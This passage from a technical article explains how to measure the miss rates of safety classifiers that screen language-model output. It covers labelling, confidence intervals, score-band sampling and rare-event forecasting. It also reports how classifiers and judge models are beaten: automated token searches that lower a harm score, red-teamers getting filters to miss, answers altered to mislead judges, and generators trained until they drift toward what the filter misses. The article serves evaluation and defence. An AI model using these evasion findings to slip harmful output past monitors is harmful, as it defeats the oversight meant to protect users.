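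The warning that rare errors are not necessarily hard to find does carry over. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible strings of 20 tokens. If a classifier erred on only one in a trillion of them, there would still be about 10^82 errors. Most would be gibberish that no generator writes in normal use, and whether attackers can find a useful one depends on how they search.

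In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) took prompts and added either 20 random tokens or 20 tokens that an automated search had chosen to lower one classifier's harm score. Of 100 searches, 49 ended with a prompt that this classifier scored as safe (two of the 49 had scored as safe from the start). Leong then scored the same prompts with a second classifier, which the search had not targeted, and raised an alarm when the two scores differed unusually widely. The alarm went off for 37 of the 49 searched prompts (75.5%) and for 6 of 49 with random tokens (12.2%).

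The searched and random tokens had the same length, so neither length nor strangeness alone explains the gap. The search had found something specific to its target. Consistent with this, pairs of classifiers that didn't include the target showed no significant difference between searched and random tokens. But the alarm measures disagreement between detectors, so the figures of 12.2% for random tokens and 75.5% for searched tokens are not miss rates. Leong also chose the 49 cases because the target scored them as safe, which made a large disagreement more likely.

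### Search without an attacker

An operator can search for a classifier's mistakes without meaning to. Any process that produces many outputs and keeps those the classifier approves will also keep the ones it approves wrongly.

Suppose the chatbot with a 2% miss rate and a 1% false-positive rate gets a question that leads to a harmful draft 99% of the time. If the system writes one draft and shows a refusal notice when the classifier blocks it, a harmful answer reaches the user about 2% of the time. Now suppose the system redraws until a draft passes, much as the injury filter did with its story continuations. Each draw has a 0.99 × 0.02, or 1.98%, chance of producing a harmful draft that passes and a 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.99%, chance of producing a harmless one that passes. Two thirds of the answers that reach the user are therefore harmful. The rate is higher with the same classifier because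 it now checks an average of about 34 drafts per question, and it can make a mistake on each one.

Choosing the best of many drafts has a similar effect. If a system writes 100 harmful drafts and shows the one with the lowest harm score, it will show the one the classifier misjudges most. Feng and colleagues treat success within *N* tries as the same quantity whether the tries come in sequence or all at once. The formula also doesn't depend on whether an attacker or the operator's own software makes the tries.

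Training the generator against the classifier changes what the generator tends to write. If training rewards every answer that passes, the generator earns the same reward for a harmless answer as for a harmful one that the classifier misses.

The effect on the miss rate can be large even when training works as its designers intended. In the running example, the classifier blocked 98 of 100 harmful answers and missed 2. Suppose training removes 90 of the 98 and leaves the 2 alone, because nothing penalised them. The generator now writes 10 harmful answers instead of 100, and the miss rate rises from 2% to 20%, although the same two answers reach users. If training also makes the missed kind more common, so that 12 get through instead of 2, the miss rate becomes 60% and users receive six times as many harmful answers as before. These numbers are invented, and the size of the effect in a real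 system would have to be measured. But a miss rate measured before such training describes a distribution of answers that the generator no longer follows.

### Many misses, few of them severe

A classifier can also have a high miss rate on ordinary output but hold up well under attack. Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 harmful answers in ordinary output are borderline, such as a vague hint that adds little to common knowledge, and the other 100 are severe. One classifier passes 270 of the borderline answers and none of the severe ones, so its ordinary miss rate is 27%. Skilled testers might still spend 200 hours each trying to get a severe answer past it and fail. A second classifier misses only one harmful answer in 1,000, but a tester gets a severe one through within an hour. The second classifier's ordinary miss rate is 270 times lower, but the first is the better choice for preventing severe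 misuse.

In the notation above, the attack test replaces *H* with a smaller set of only severe items. If the testers had counted borderline answers as successes, they would probably have beaten the first classifier in minutes. The injury study had this problem because many of the contractors' successes against the final classifier were mild.

There is some evidence that ordinary errors tend to be borderline. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, studied a visual task in which they knew the correct answer for every possible input. With nearly unlimited training data, errors on ordinary test inputs lay mostly near the true boundary between the classes, where people also find the task harder. Errors found by searching lay almost everywhere, and many were obvious mistakes. When Kindermans and Staats restricted the search to inputs that the task itself could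 produce, the number of such errors fell by 90%, and those that remained tended to be near the boundary.

If text classifiers behave in the same way, a classifier with a high miss rate may be missing mostly doubtful cases. That would not show that it reliably catches severe ones, because an unrestricted search in the same experiment still found blatant errors far from the boundary. The first classifier in the example deserves trust on severe harm because skilled people searched for severe failures and found none; an ordinary sample without severe misses would not have been enough evidence.

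## Fixing the harm definition, the system and the threshold

In the injury study, both tests used the same classifiers, thresholds and written definition of an injury, so the contrast between two misses in 2,447 and a failure every 13 minutes is meaningful. If the contractors had attacked a different version of the classifiers or a looser threshold, that alone could have produced the gap. Before either test, a tester has to decide what counts as harm, which system to test, what threshold to use and who will label the results.

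### What counts as harm

A harm definition needs to cover what is allowed as well as what is not. Sharma and colleagues listed both. In their chemical-weapons example, the harmful list includes scaling up production of restricted chemicals, and the harmless list includes explaining high-school chemistry. They used the lists to generate training data and found that the harmless list was essential for limiting refusals of legitimate requests.

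A miss rate can't be compared with an attack result if the two use different definitions of harm. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) rates answers from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance) and counts 3 (partial compliance) and above as harmful. Its labellers judged whether the model was trying to comply, so a recipe that would never work could still score 5. Sharma and colleagues instead graded answers against a list of expected technical details, and counted an answer as harmful if it scored at least half as many points as an answer from a model without safeguards. An answer that tries to comply but gets the chemistry wrong by making it up is harmful under the first definition and probably harmless under the second.

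Borderline items need a rule too. When preparing training data, Ziegler's team treated "Unsure" as injurious and gave tied items the more injurious label. A stricter or looser rule would also be defensible, provided both tests use it.

The rule matters most in the attack test, because anyone rewarded for each success has a reason to submit the easiest items that count, and those lie near the edge of the definition. Contractors in the injury study used a rewriting tool with the instruction that their label "should still clearly be a Yes", but many of their successes were borderline.

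Suppose six of ten testers beat a classifier within 20 hours, five of them with borderline answers, while most of the harmful answers in the ordinary sample are severe. The 60% failure rate then mostly reflects borderline harm and the miss rate mostly reflects severe harm, even though both tests used the same written definition. Rescoring the attacks to count only severe answers gives a failure rate of 10%, but this may be too low, because the other five testers may have stopped looking once they had a success. Testers therefore need to know the required severity before they start.

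Changing the threshold can alter a result considerably. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as high-risk if it drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. Thirteen attacks on their older system met that standard, but only four drew such answers to all eight.

### Which system, and what counts as one item

The tester also has to say which layers are switched on. If a generator refuses 90% of harmful requests and the classifier misses 2% of the harmful answers that remain, the miss rate for the whole system is 0.2% of harmful requests. Either rate can be compared with an attack result, but only if the attack was tested with the same layers switched on.

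Versions of a system are easy to mix up, even within one publication. In Sharma and colleagues' study, the classifiers that faced more than 3,000 hours of human red-teaming refused far more requests than the team's later ones. The often-quoted increase of 0.38 percentage points in refusals comes from the later classifiers, which the team built on a smaller model, trained to block chemical-weapons information and tested with automated attacks. Quoting the 3,000 hours and the 0.38 points together combines results from different systems.

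Some systems run several classifiers in sequence. In the newest system that Cunningham and colleagues describe, the first stage sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second stage that uses more compute, and the system as a whole blocks 0.05%. Counting each first-stage flag as a block would overstate the block rate about a hundredfold.

The unit of counting can be a message, an exchange (a question with its answer) or a whole conversation. Take a conversation with five harmful messages and a classifier that misses each with a probability of 2%, independently:

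| What counts as a miss | Result |
|---|---|
| A harmful message passes | 2% of harmful messages |
| At least one of the five passes | 9.6% of harmful conversations |
| All five pass | About 3 in a billion harmful conversations |

Real misses would probably cluster within a conversation, bringing the three figures closer together. The false alarm rate also rises with the size of the unit. A classifier that blocks 1% of harmless messages will interrupt about 18% of harmless 20-message conversations.

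The unit scored should match what the classifier sees in use. When an attack hid an instruction in a document or email, Biswas scored the instruction in that context, because scoring it alone would measure something else.

Answers that the system cuts off partway need their own scoring rule. In tests on stored attacks, Cunningham and colleagues graded the complete answer for harm but counted the attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point. They acknowledge that this may understate the attackers' success. A flag near the end comes too late if the user has already received the useful part.

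### Choosing a threshold

Redwood and Anthropic chose their thresholds by very different rules. Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood based theirs on story quality. Contractors compared pairs of continuations, and the researchers used these preferences to estimate how often readers would prefer the filtered generator to the unfiltered one at each threshold. A result of 50% meant no loss of quality. The researchers chose the lowest threshold at which the lower end of the 95% interval stayed above 48%. The resulting thresholds for the four classifiers ranged from 0.0017 to 0.0021. Using the same rule for all four was fairer than using the same number, because a score of 0.002 need not mean the same thing for different classifiers.

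For their earlier systems, Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic set the threshold so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. For the two-stage system, they calibrated only the second stage this way. Others can repeat this calibration because WildChat is public, but the refusal rate on WildChat isn't the rate in deployment. On Anthropic's own traffic, the three systems refused between 0.036% and 0.073%.

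Redwood's false-positive rate of about 25% and Anthropic's refusal rate of 0.1% are so far apart that miss rates measured at the two settings can't be compared. A simple model shows how much the setting matters. Assume that harmless and harmful items have scores that follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart that the classifier misses 0.08% of harmful items when it blocks 25% of harmless ones. Moving only the threshold gives:

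| Harmless items blocked | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0.08% |
| 5% | 1.4% |
| 1% | 7% |
| 0.1% | 23% |

These figures come from the assumed curves, so they don't estimate how Redwood's classifier would have performed. But they show that a miss rate can rise almost 300-fold without any change to the classifier. Under the same assumptions, another classifier that misses 5% of harmful items while blocking 0.1% of harmless ones is better than Redwood's, because at Redwood's setting it would miss only about 1 in 40,000 harmful items.

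### Freezing the threshold before the attack

The threshold has to stay fixed once attacks begin. Say that six testers get harmful answers past a threshold of 0.5, with scores between 0.31 and 0.48. The company then lowers the threshold to 0.3, rescores the same answers and reports no failures. But the testers stopped because their answers scored below 0.5, and they would have kept going if the threshold had been 0.3. The company also measured its false-positive rate and its miss rate on ordinary output at the old threshold, so neither rate applies to the new one.

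When Redwood's contractors were collecting training examples, a snippet counted as a success if its score fell below 0.05. For the contractors' timed attacks, Ziegler and colleagues required a score below the working threshold of about 0.002. A snippet that scored 0.03 would have counted only in the first exercise, so attack times from that exercise would have made the deployed filter look easier to beat than it was.

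Biswas set each of three detectors to block 1% of harmless prompts in one collection, then kept that threshold for other kinds of data. Miss rates ranged from 1% to 97%. The missed attacks consistently scored close to zero, with an average severity of at least 0.99. Choosing a new threshold for each collection would have hidden how poorly the original threshold worked on other data.

Other settings can leak information from the attack test in the same way. When Cunningham and colleagues combined pairs of classifiers, they chose each classifier's weight to minimise successful attacks on the test set, which tends to make the measured failure rate too low. The effect was probably small for their best pair, because equal weights did nearly as well.

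### How label errors limit the miss rate

A miss rate can't be more accurate than the labels behind it. Suppose a sample contains 10,000 harmful answers and reviewers overlook 1% of them, or 100. They label the other 9,900 as harmful, and the classifier passes 10 of those, so the company reports a miss rate of 0.1%. Nobody knows what the classifier did with the 100 overlooked answers. If it blocked them all, the true miss rate is 0.1%, but if it passed them all, the true rate is 110 in 10,000, or 1.1%. The higher figure is plausible because harm subtle enough to escape a reviewer may well escape a classifier too.

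The injury study has the same limit. Its reviewers found 2,447 injuries. If they overlooked 1% of all injuries, there were about 25 more, and a classifier with two recorded misses could have a true miss rate anywhere from 0.08% to 1.1%.

Having two reviewers label each item and a third settle disagreements reduces this error. If each reviewer independently overlooks 5% of harmful items, about 0.7% of them are still mislabelled, which is too high to establish a miss rate of 0.1%. The gain also disappears when reviewers overlook the same items, because the third reviewer never sees an item that the first two both mislabel.

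Ziegler and colleagues took further precautions. Labellers had to match the researchers' answers on ten test snippets and didn't know where each snippet came from. Their disagreement rate on ordinary snippets was only 0.39%, but because injuries were rare, that amounts to about one disagreement for every six snippets that ended up labelled injurious.

### When a model does the labelling

Having people read every answer is expensive, so many studies use a language model, called a judge, to decide which answers are harmful. The judge's errors affect the results just as a human reviewer's do.

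Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges with the majority vote of three people on 596 answers to harmful requests. People marked about 45% of the answers as harmful. The last column below, calculated from Gao's figures, gives the attack success rate based on each judge's labels.

| Judge | Harmful answers it caught | Attack success rate it implies |
|---|---|---|
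| HarmBench classifier, trained for this task | 97% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, prompted | 65% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 17% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted | 6% | 3% |

The same answers could therefore produce a reported success rate of 3% or 53%, depending on the judge. Gao used small models and did not tune their instructions, so stronger judges may do better. He suggests multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its "harmful" verdicts that people confirm. This lowers the trained classifier's 53% to 44%, close to the human figure, but it can't correct for harmful answers that the other judges missed.

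A judge that does well on one set of answers may do badly when their style changes. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite 100 answers in other styles, and new human labels matched the original ones at least 99% of the time. Rewriting the answers as stories raised the HarmBench judge's miss rate from 12% to 36%, which is 12 more misses in a set with only 50 harmful answers. The researchers also altered answers to mislead judges while leaving the harmful content in place. This raised the miss rate of WildGuard, the best judge on the original answers, from 2% to 100%. In Gao's check of 80 altered answers, the alterations also misled one of two human reviewers twice.

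Judges also raise false alarms, and attacks that make many attempts accumulate more of them. Schwinn and colleagues had people label 6,642 attack outputs that one judge had flagged as harmful. By their counts, people agreed with the judge in only 1,437 cases, or 22%, though the paper's text swaps the percentages for agreement and disagreement. On a balanced subset, four other judges performed only slightly better than chance. The study left out every output the first judge had passed, so it measures false alarms much better than missed harm, and its items were probably harder to judge than average.

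Even a small false-alarm rate in the judge can ruin both measurements. In the running example, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers would add 999 false positives to the 100 harmful answers. If the judge's errors are independent of the classifier's, the classifier passes about 989 of those 999, and its apparent miss rate jumps from 2% to about 90%. In an attack test, the same judge has a 63% chance of reporting at least one successful attack among 100 harmless answers.

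Using several judges helps less than it might seem. Judges disagreed substantially in two studies of attacks spread over several messages. Those in *ShallowDefend* (2026) were only moderately correlated, and two in *MultiBreak* (2026) gave success rates about 30% apart for the same models. Agreement doesn't prove accuracy either, since Schwinn and colleagues found types of request on which judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong. Shared errors are especially dangerous when the judge resembles the classifier under test. In the extreme case, a company that used its classifier as the judge, at the same threshold, would always measure a miss rate of zero.

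People can recheck every apparent miss and attack success because there are usually few enough to read. Rechecking removes false alarms but can't find harm the judge overlooked, so people also need to label a random sample of the answers it marked harmless.

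## Measuring the miss rate on ordinary output

Once a tester has fixed the harm definition, the system, the threshold and the labelling rules, measuring the ordinary miss rate takes six steps:

1. Define the traffic that the miss rate will describe.
2. Draw a random sample of what the generator writes, before the classifier removes anything.
3. Have people label each item without seeing the classifier's verdict.
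4. Count the harmful items, and divide the number that the classifier passed by that total.
5. Calculate an interval that shows how far chance could have moved the result.
6. Repeat the measurement when the generator, the users or the classifier changes.

Labeling accounts for most of the cost of measuring the miss rate. Harmful outputs are rare and a good classifier misses few of them, so a tester may have to label hundreds of thousands of outputs to find a handful of misses.

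### Defining and sampling the traffic

A classifier's miss rate depends on the mix of harmful items. Suppose it misses 0.5% of harmful answers in English and 10% of those in other languages. If 5% of the harmful answers are in other languages, the overall miss rate is about 1%. If the company launches in new countries and that share grows to 20%, the rate rises to 2.4%, even though the classifier is the same. Anyone reporting a miss rate should therefore state the product, languages and dates it covers, and the generator's version and settings.

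Records of past use are the obvious source of test data. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from them or from a small beta test, but note that a beta test can't capture later changes. Some live traffic comes from people trying to defeat the classifier. Their messages don't belong in a measure of ordinary output, but deleting everything that looks like an attack would also delete difficult ordinary requests. A safer approach is to write down what counts as an attack, label those messages along with the rest, and report them separately.

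The injury filter team labelled the generator's sentences before any filtering. Ziegler told Filan that this let them use one set of labels for all four classifiers and simulate how each complete system would have behaved. Labelling each system's filtered output would have taken four times as many labels.

Unfiltered output is harder to get from a deployed chatbot. If the classifier blocks a request before the generator writes anything, there is no answer to label, and if it stops an answer partway, the rest is never written. The company can rerun a random sample of requests in a closed environment, where the classifier records its scores but blocks nothing. If the system replaces blocked drafts with new ones, the sample should include the blocked drafts.

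Answers from the same conversation tend to resemble each other, so ten of them provide less information than ten answers from ten conversations. With *k* answers per conversation and a correlation of ρ between them, the effective sample size shrinks by a factor of 1 + (*k* − 1)ρ. For ten answers and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so 1,000 answers provide about as much information as 270 independent ones. Taking one answer from each conversation avoids the problem.

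### Labelling only what the classifier flagged

Many companies send flagged messages to human reviewers, so they already have labels for those messages, but these labels can't reveal any misses. In the running example, the classifier blocked 1,097 answers, of which 98 were harmful. A reviewer who labels only the blocked answers sees that the classifier blocked all 98 harmful ones and calculates a miss rate of zero. The result would also be zero for a classifier that caught only 10 of the 100 harmful answers. The labels do measure the share of blocks that were correct, here 98 out of 1,097, or about 9%.

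This error is harder to notice when an older classifier has chosen the sample. Suppose the company tests a replacement on the 98 harmful answers that the old classifier caught, and the replacement blocks 97 of them. The company reports a miss rate of about 1%. But the test leaves out the two answers that the old classifier missed, and if the replacement misses those too, its true miss rate is 3%.

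User complaints and keyword searches find only the harm that somebody noticed or anticipated. They are useful for finding individual misses, but they can't be used to estimate the miss rate.

### What a handful of misses can show

The baseline injury filter missed 2 of 2,447 harmful sentences in ordinary stories, or 0.08%. A classifier with a true miss rate of 0.04% or 0.2% could also have produced two misses by chance. The exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the count. For a 95% interval:

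- the upper limit is the miss rate at which a sample of this size would contain two or fewer misses only 2.5% of the time
- the lower limit is the miss rate at which it would contain two or more misses only 2.5% of the time

If the true miss rate were 0.295%, a tester would expect 7.2 misses among 2,447 items and would see two or fewer in 2.5% of samples. If it were 0.0099%, the tester would expect 0.24 misses and would see two or more in 2.5% of samples. The interval therefore runs from about 0.01% to 0.30%, a 30-fold range.

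| Misses | Harmful items | Miss rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 2% | 0.24% to 7.0% |
| 2 | 2,447 | 0.08% | 0.01% to 0.30% |
| 3 | 2,447 | 0.12% | 0.03% to 0.36% |

The first row shows the chatbot from the running example. The measured miss rate is 2%, but the true rate could be 7%, because only the 100 harmful answers among the 100,000 labelled ones are used to calculate it.

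The more familiar method of adding and subtracting about two standard errors works badly with so few misses. For 2 in 2,447 it gives −0.03% to 0.19%, which includes impossible negative rates and puts the upper limit too low. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use the exact interval to show how uncertain even a large sample can be. If 10 of 10,000 outputs are harmful, the interval runs from 0.048% to 0.18%. (The paper prints the upper limit as 0.018%, which is below the lower limit and must be a slip.)

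When the classifier misses nothing, there is a shortcut called the rule of three. If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance of no misses among *n* harmful items is (1 − *m*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *m* gives approximately:

- upper limit = 3 / *n*

If a classifier misses none of 100 harmful items, the tester can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below 3%. If it misses none of 3,000, the limit is 0.1%. These limits are one-sided, with the whole 5% on the upper side. The exact interval splits the 5% between two sides, which raises the upper limit to about 3.7 / *n*, where *n* is the number of harmful items.

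By the same rule, the company needs 3,000 harmful answers and no misses to show that the chatbot's miss rate is below 0.1%. If 0.1% of answers are harmful, finding that many means labelling about three million answers. Even a classifier with a true miss rate of 0.03% would have only about a 41% chance of passing this test. To have a good chance of passing, the company has to plan for a larger sample and allow a few misses.

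These intervals reflect only random sampling error. Harm that the labellers overlook adds uncertainty that a larger sample doesn't reduce.

### Telling two good classifiers apart

Suppose a new training method halves the miss rate from 0.08% to 0.04%. To detect a change from *m*₁ to *m*₂ using a separate sample for each classifier, a tester needs about this many harmful items per classifier:

- *n* = 7.85 × (*m*₁ + *m*₂) / (*m*₁ − *m*₂)²

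The 7.85 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The formula gives 7.85 × 0.0012 / 0.00000016, or about 59,000. The injury study had 2,447, about one twenty-fourth as many. At the study's prevalence of 2.4%, finding that many would have required the team to label about 2.4 million snippets for each classifier. At roughly 33 cents a snippet, based on the team's own estimate, the labels would have cost about $800,000 per classifier.

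Running both classifiers on the same items can reduce the number of harmful items needed. Only the items where their verdicts differ help to show which classifier is better. In the best case, the new classifier fixes half of the old one's misses and adds none. Six differences, all in the new classifier's favour, are then enough for a significant result. For an 80% chance of finding at least six, the tester needs about 20,000 harmful items, or roughly 800,000 snippets at the injury study's prevalence. If the two classifiers' misses are independent, sharing the sample saves almost nothing, and the tester again needs about 59,000 harmful items.

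The injury study's comparison of the baseline and final classifiers depended on one snippet for each. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledged that random sampling is a very inefficient way to measure a highly reliable classifier.

### Labelling by score band

A tester can save labels by using the classifier's scores to decide where to look. The method is to divide the outputs into bands by score, label a random sample from each band, and scale each result up to the size of its band. Suppose a company has scored a million outputs and labels 13,000 of them:

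| Band | Outputs | Labelled | Harmful in sample | Estimated harmful in band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 40,000 |
| Just below the threshold | 20,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 400 |
| Low score | 900,000 | 9,000 | 0 | 0 |

The classifier passed the outputs in the lower two bands, so the estimate is 400 misses out of 40,400 harmful outputs, or about 1.0%.

The sample counts have to be scaled up before calculating the miss rate, because the company deliberately labelled a much larger share of the outputs just below the threshold. The sample contains 1,040 harmful outputs, 40 of them misses, and dividing these raw counts would give a misleading miss rate of 3.8%.

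None of the 9,000 outputs sampled from the low band were harmful, but by the rule of three, up to 3 in 9,000 outputs in that band, or one in 3,000, could still be harmful. Across 900,000 outputs, that would add 300 misses and raise the miss rate to 700 out of 40,700, or about 1.7%.

The low band has such a large effect because each label in it stands for 100 outputs, compared with 10 in the band above. One harmful output among the 9,000 would have added 100 misses to the estimate and raised the rate to about 1.2%. The flagged band matters much less because flagged outputs count only in the denominator. Its sample could be off by about two percentage points, and the estimate would still be between about 0.95% and 1.04%.

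Extra labels therefore lower the upper limit most when the company uses them on the low band. Labelling all 20,000 outputs just below the threshold would show how many of those are harmful, but the low band could still contain as many as 300 harmful outputs. Doubling the low-band sample to 18,000 and again finding no harmful outputs would reduce that 300 to 150, and the upper limit from 1.7% to about 1.4%.

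The bands tighten the lower end of the interval more than the upper end, compared with a random sample of 13,000 outputs. A random sample would contain about 525 harmful outputs and five misses, with an interval from 0.3% to 2.2%. With the bands, chance in the middle band alone would move the estimate between about 0.7% and 1.3%. But the company still has to search 900,000 low-scoring outputs for harmful ones that may be very rare, and the scores do little to narrow the search.

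The amount of harm missed in the low band depends on how the classifier fails. If it is uncertain about difficult cases, most misses will score just below the threshold. If it is confidently wrong, as the detectors in Biswas's study were about the attacks they missed, the misses will be in the low band. A second classifier of a different design can help by identifying low-scoring outputs to put in a separate band. The company still needs a random sample of the remainder, because both classifiers may have missed harmful outputs there.

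### Estimating failures too rare to sample

If a miss occurs once in a billion outputs, an ordinary sample will almost certainly contain none. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that a sample with no instances of an event can't distinguish a probability of 10^−10 from one of 10^−20. They tested ways of estimating such probabilities on three very small language models. The rare event was the model producing a particular next token, given random input from one of eight sources, such as strings of Python code. They found the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, by running the models on about 4.3 billion inputs from each source. Each method then estimated them using only about 65,000 runs of the model.

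The best methods used importance sampling. The tester draws from a different distribution, in which the rare event is common, and gives each result a weight to correct for this. If *p*(*x*) is the probability of drawing *x* in normal use and *q*(*x*) is its probability under the altered distribution, then:

- probability of the event = average, over draws from *q*, of *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*) if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't

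Suppose a generator gives a harmful answer to some request once in 10,000 tries, and an altered copy does so once in 10. Of 500 answers from the copy, about 50 are harmful. If the original is 1,000 times less likely than the copy to give each of those answers, each gets a weight of 1/1,000, and the estimated rate for the original is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. Sampling the original 500 times would probably have produced no harmful answers.

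Angell and colleagues built such copies of five open language models by changing their internal activations to make harmful answers more likely. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the estimates from ordinary sampling. The method requires access to the model's weights. A language model judged which answers were harmful, so its mistakes carry over into the estimates.

In principle, an operator could do the same for a classifier's misses by defining the event as "the answer is harmful and the classifier passes it". This would estimate misses per item generated, and dividing by the prevalence of harmful answers would give the miss rate. The altered generator would have to produce the kinds of harmful answer that the classifier misses, because one that produced only obvious harm would yield few misses.

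Wu and Hilton note that any red-teaming method can become an importance-sampling method if the tester can calculate the weights. This is usually impossible when people do the red-teaming. The tester can get the probability of a given sentence from the generator, but nobody knows the probability that a contractor with a rewriting tool would arrive at it. The contractors' successes in the injury study therefore can't be converted into a miss rate on ordinary output.

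An alternative, multilevel splitting, replaces one very rare event with a series of less rare ones. The tester scores a group of random inputs by how close each comes to causing a failure, keeps the highest-scoring ones, makes varied copies of them, and repeats. If a tenth of the inputs pass each of six levels, the estimated probability of a failure is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, even though the tester only has to measure one-in-ten events. Webb and colleagues had used the method on image classifiers, and Ziegler and colleagues suggested it for measuring filters like theirs more precisely.

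Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, adapted splitting to language models by searching over a model's internal activations instead of its input text. They did this partly because text searches often found no input that triggered the rarest events, which produced estimates of exactly zero. A zero from a failed search isn't evidence that the event can't happen.

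They also found that the best method depended on whether overestimates or underestimates were worse. When the two counted about equally, splitting did better than its main alternative on two of the three models and about as well on the third. The alternative, which treats parts of a model's activations as independent and recombines them, tended to overestimate, so it could do better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily. Someone deciding whether a filter is safe to deploy may reasonably prefer a method that tends to overestimate.

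Both studies used tiny models and single-token events that a program can check. Harm in a full answer is much harder to check. To estimate a classifier's misses, splitting would need a score for how close an answer comes to being both harmful and passed, and the classifier's own score covers only whether the answer would pass. If a language model judged harm, each round would select for answers that the judge rates harmful and the classifier rates safe, so the search might end up with harmless answers that the judge had wrongly flagged. People would have to check the final answers, and preferably some from every level.

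### Forecasting from the riskiest requests

Jones and colleagues forecast the risk in a large deployment from a small test that may contain no failures. For each test request, they first measure the elicitation probability *p*, their term for the probability that the generator responds with the unwanted behaviour. A tester can estimate *p* by sampling many answers to the same request. To save computation, Jones and colleagues mostly used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate without sampling.

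These probabilities can differ by many orders of magnitude, so the second step converts each one to a score:

- ψ = −log(−log *p*)

A higher score means a riskier request.

The third step takes the ten highest scores and plots each against the logarithm of the share of requests that score higher. Results from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values, suggest that these points should lie close to a straight line for many kinds of data. If *S*(ψ) is the share of requests scoring above ψ, the line is:

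- log *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

where ordinary least squares supplies *a* and *b*.

In the last step, the tester extends the line to the point where *S* is 1/*n*, because the riskiest of *n* requests should score at about the level that one request in *n* exceeds. The score at that point is −(log *n* + *b*) / *a*, which the tester converts back to a probability.

In the invented example below, each tenfold increase in the number of requests halves the exponent of the probability, so the plot is a straight line.

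| Riskiest request in | Probability of the behaviour | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | forecast |

A test of 1,000 requests with one answer each would almost certainly find no instance of the behaviour, even though a deployment with 100,000 requests would be expected to include one request that produces it about a tenth of the time.

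Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they forecast misuse from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. For the single riskiest request, 72% of forecasts were that close across all the sample sizes they tried.

For the riskiest request, the forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% above, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

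The forecast assumes that attackers don't adapt and that the test requests and deployment requests come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues simulated misuse by having a language model write 100,000 requests from a fixed instruction. Their largest simulated deployments were about a thousand times the size of the test, so they did not check forecasts for billions of requests.

### Where the forecasts fail

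Later work found that the forecasts can be consistently too low. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to real user messages marked as toxic in WildChat and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, they used 250 messages to forecast the highest risk among 2,050 others, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

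They trace the error to several causes. Random variation in the highest test scores usually makes the forecast somewhat too high. If the true relationship curves, the straight line can be wrong in either direction. The most dangerous error for a safety test comes from a rare kind of request that is missing from the test set. Suppose one request in 500 is of a kind the system handles very badly. A test of 100 requests has an 82% chance of containing none, but a deployment of 5,000 will almost certainly include some. If the test contains none, the line describes only the common requests, and the forecast can be far too low.

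This may explain why the method did better in the original study. A language model wrote all of that study's requests for each substance from the same instruction, so they were probably more alike than real users' messages. An operator forecasting from ordinary traffic is closer to the WildChat case. The test was narrow, though, since it looked only at the first word of a reply.

Angell and colleagues got more encouraging results with 7,725 rewordings of 309 harmful requests, 25 for each request. They used 30% of the rewordings to forecast the highest risk in the other 70%, and the forecasts were close. But they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request must have appeared in both parts. The experiment shows that the method can predict the effect of new wordings of known requests, which is easier than predicting that of new requests.

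In the same experiment, Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer to one request was about 5 in a trillion with the original wording and 1.5 in 1,000 with the riskiest of the 25 rewordings. A test set that replaces users' words with one tidy version of each request would miss this effect of wording.

### Applying the forecast to a classifier

Jones and colleagues forecast how generators behave, so using their method for a classifier's misses would need its own validation. The natural change is to let *p* be the probability that the generator writes a harmful answer to a request and the classifier passes it. The scoring, the line and the extrapolation would stay the same.

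Measuring *p* would be much harder. No single sentence's probability stands for every possible miss, so the tester would have to sample many answers to each request and check which were harmful. For 1,000 requests with 100 answers each, that means checking 100,000 answers, and a request with a probability well below 1% would usually show no misses. Jones and colleagues suggest stopping sampling early for requests that are clearly not among the riskiest, because the line uses only the top ten. Importance sampling could further reduce the number of answers needed.

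The forecast would also differ from the miss rate because it would estimate how bad the riskiest request is likely to be, or how likely a deployment of a given size is to have at least one miss. A company could report both, using a labelled sample for the miss rate and a forecast for the chance of a rare failure in a large deployment.

Before relying on such a forecast, a company can test it on requests it has already collected by fitting the line to 1,000 of them and comparing the forecast with the results for another 50,000. Repeating the test with several random splits would show how much the forecast depends on which requests are chosen. It would not reveal an error caused by a kind of request missing from the whole collection.

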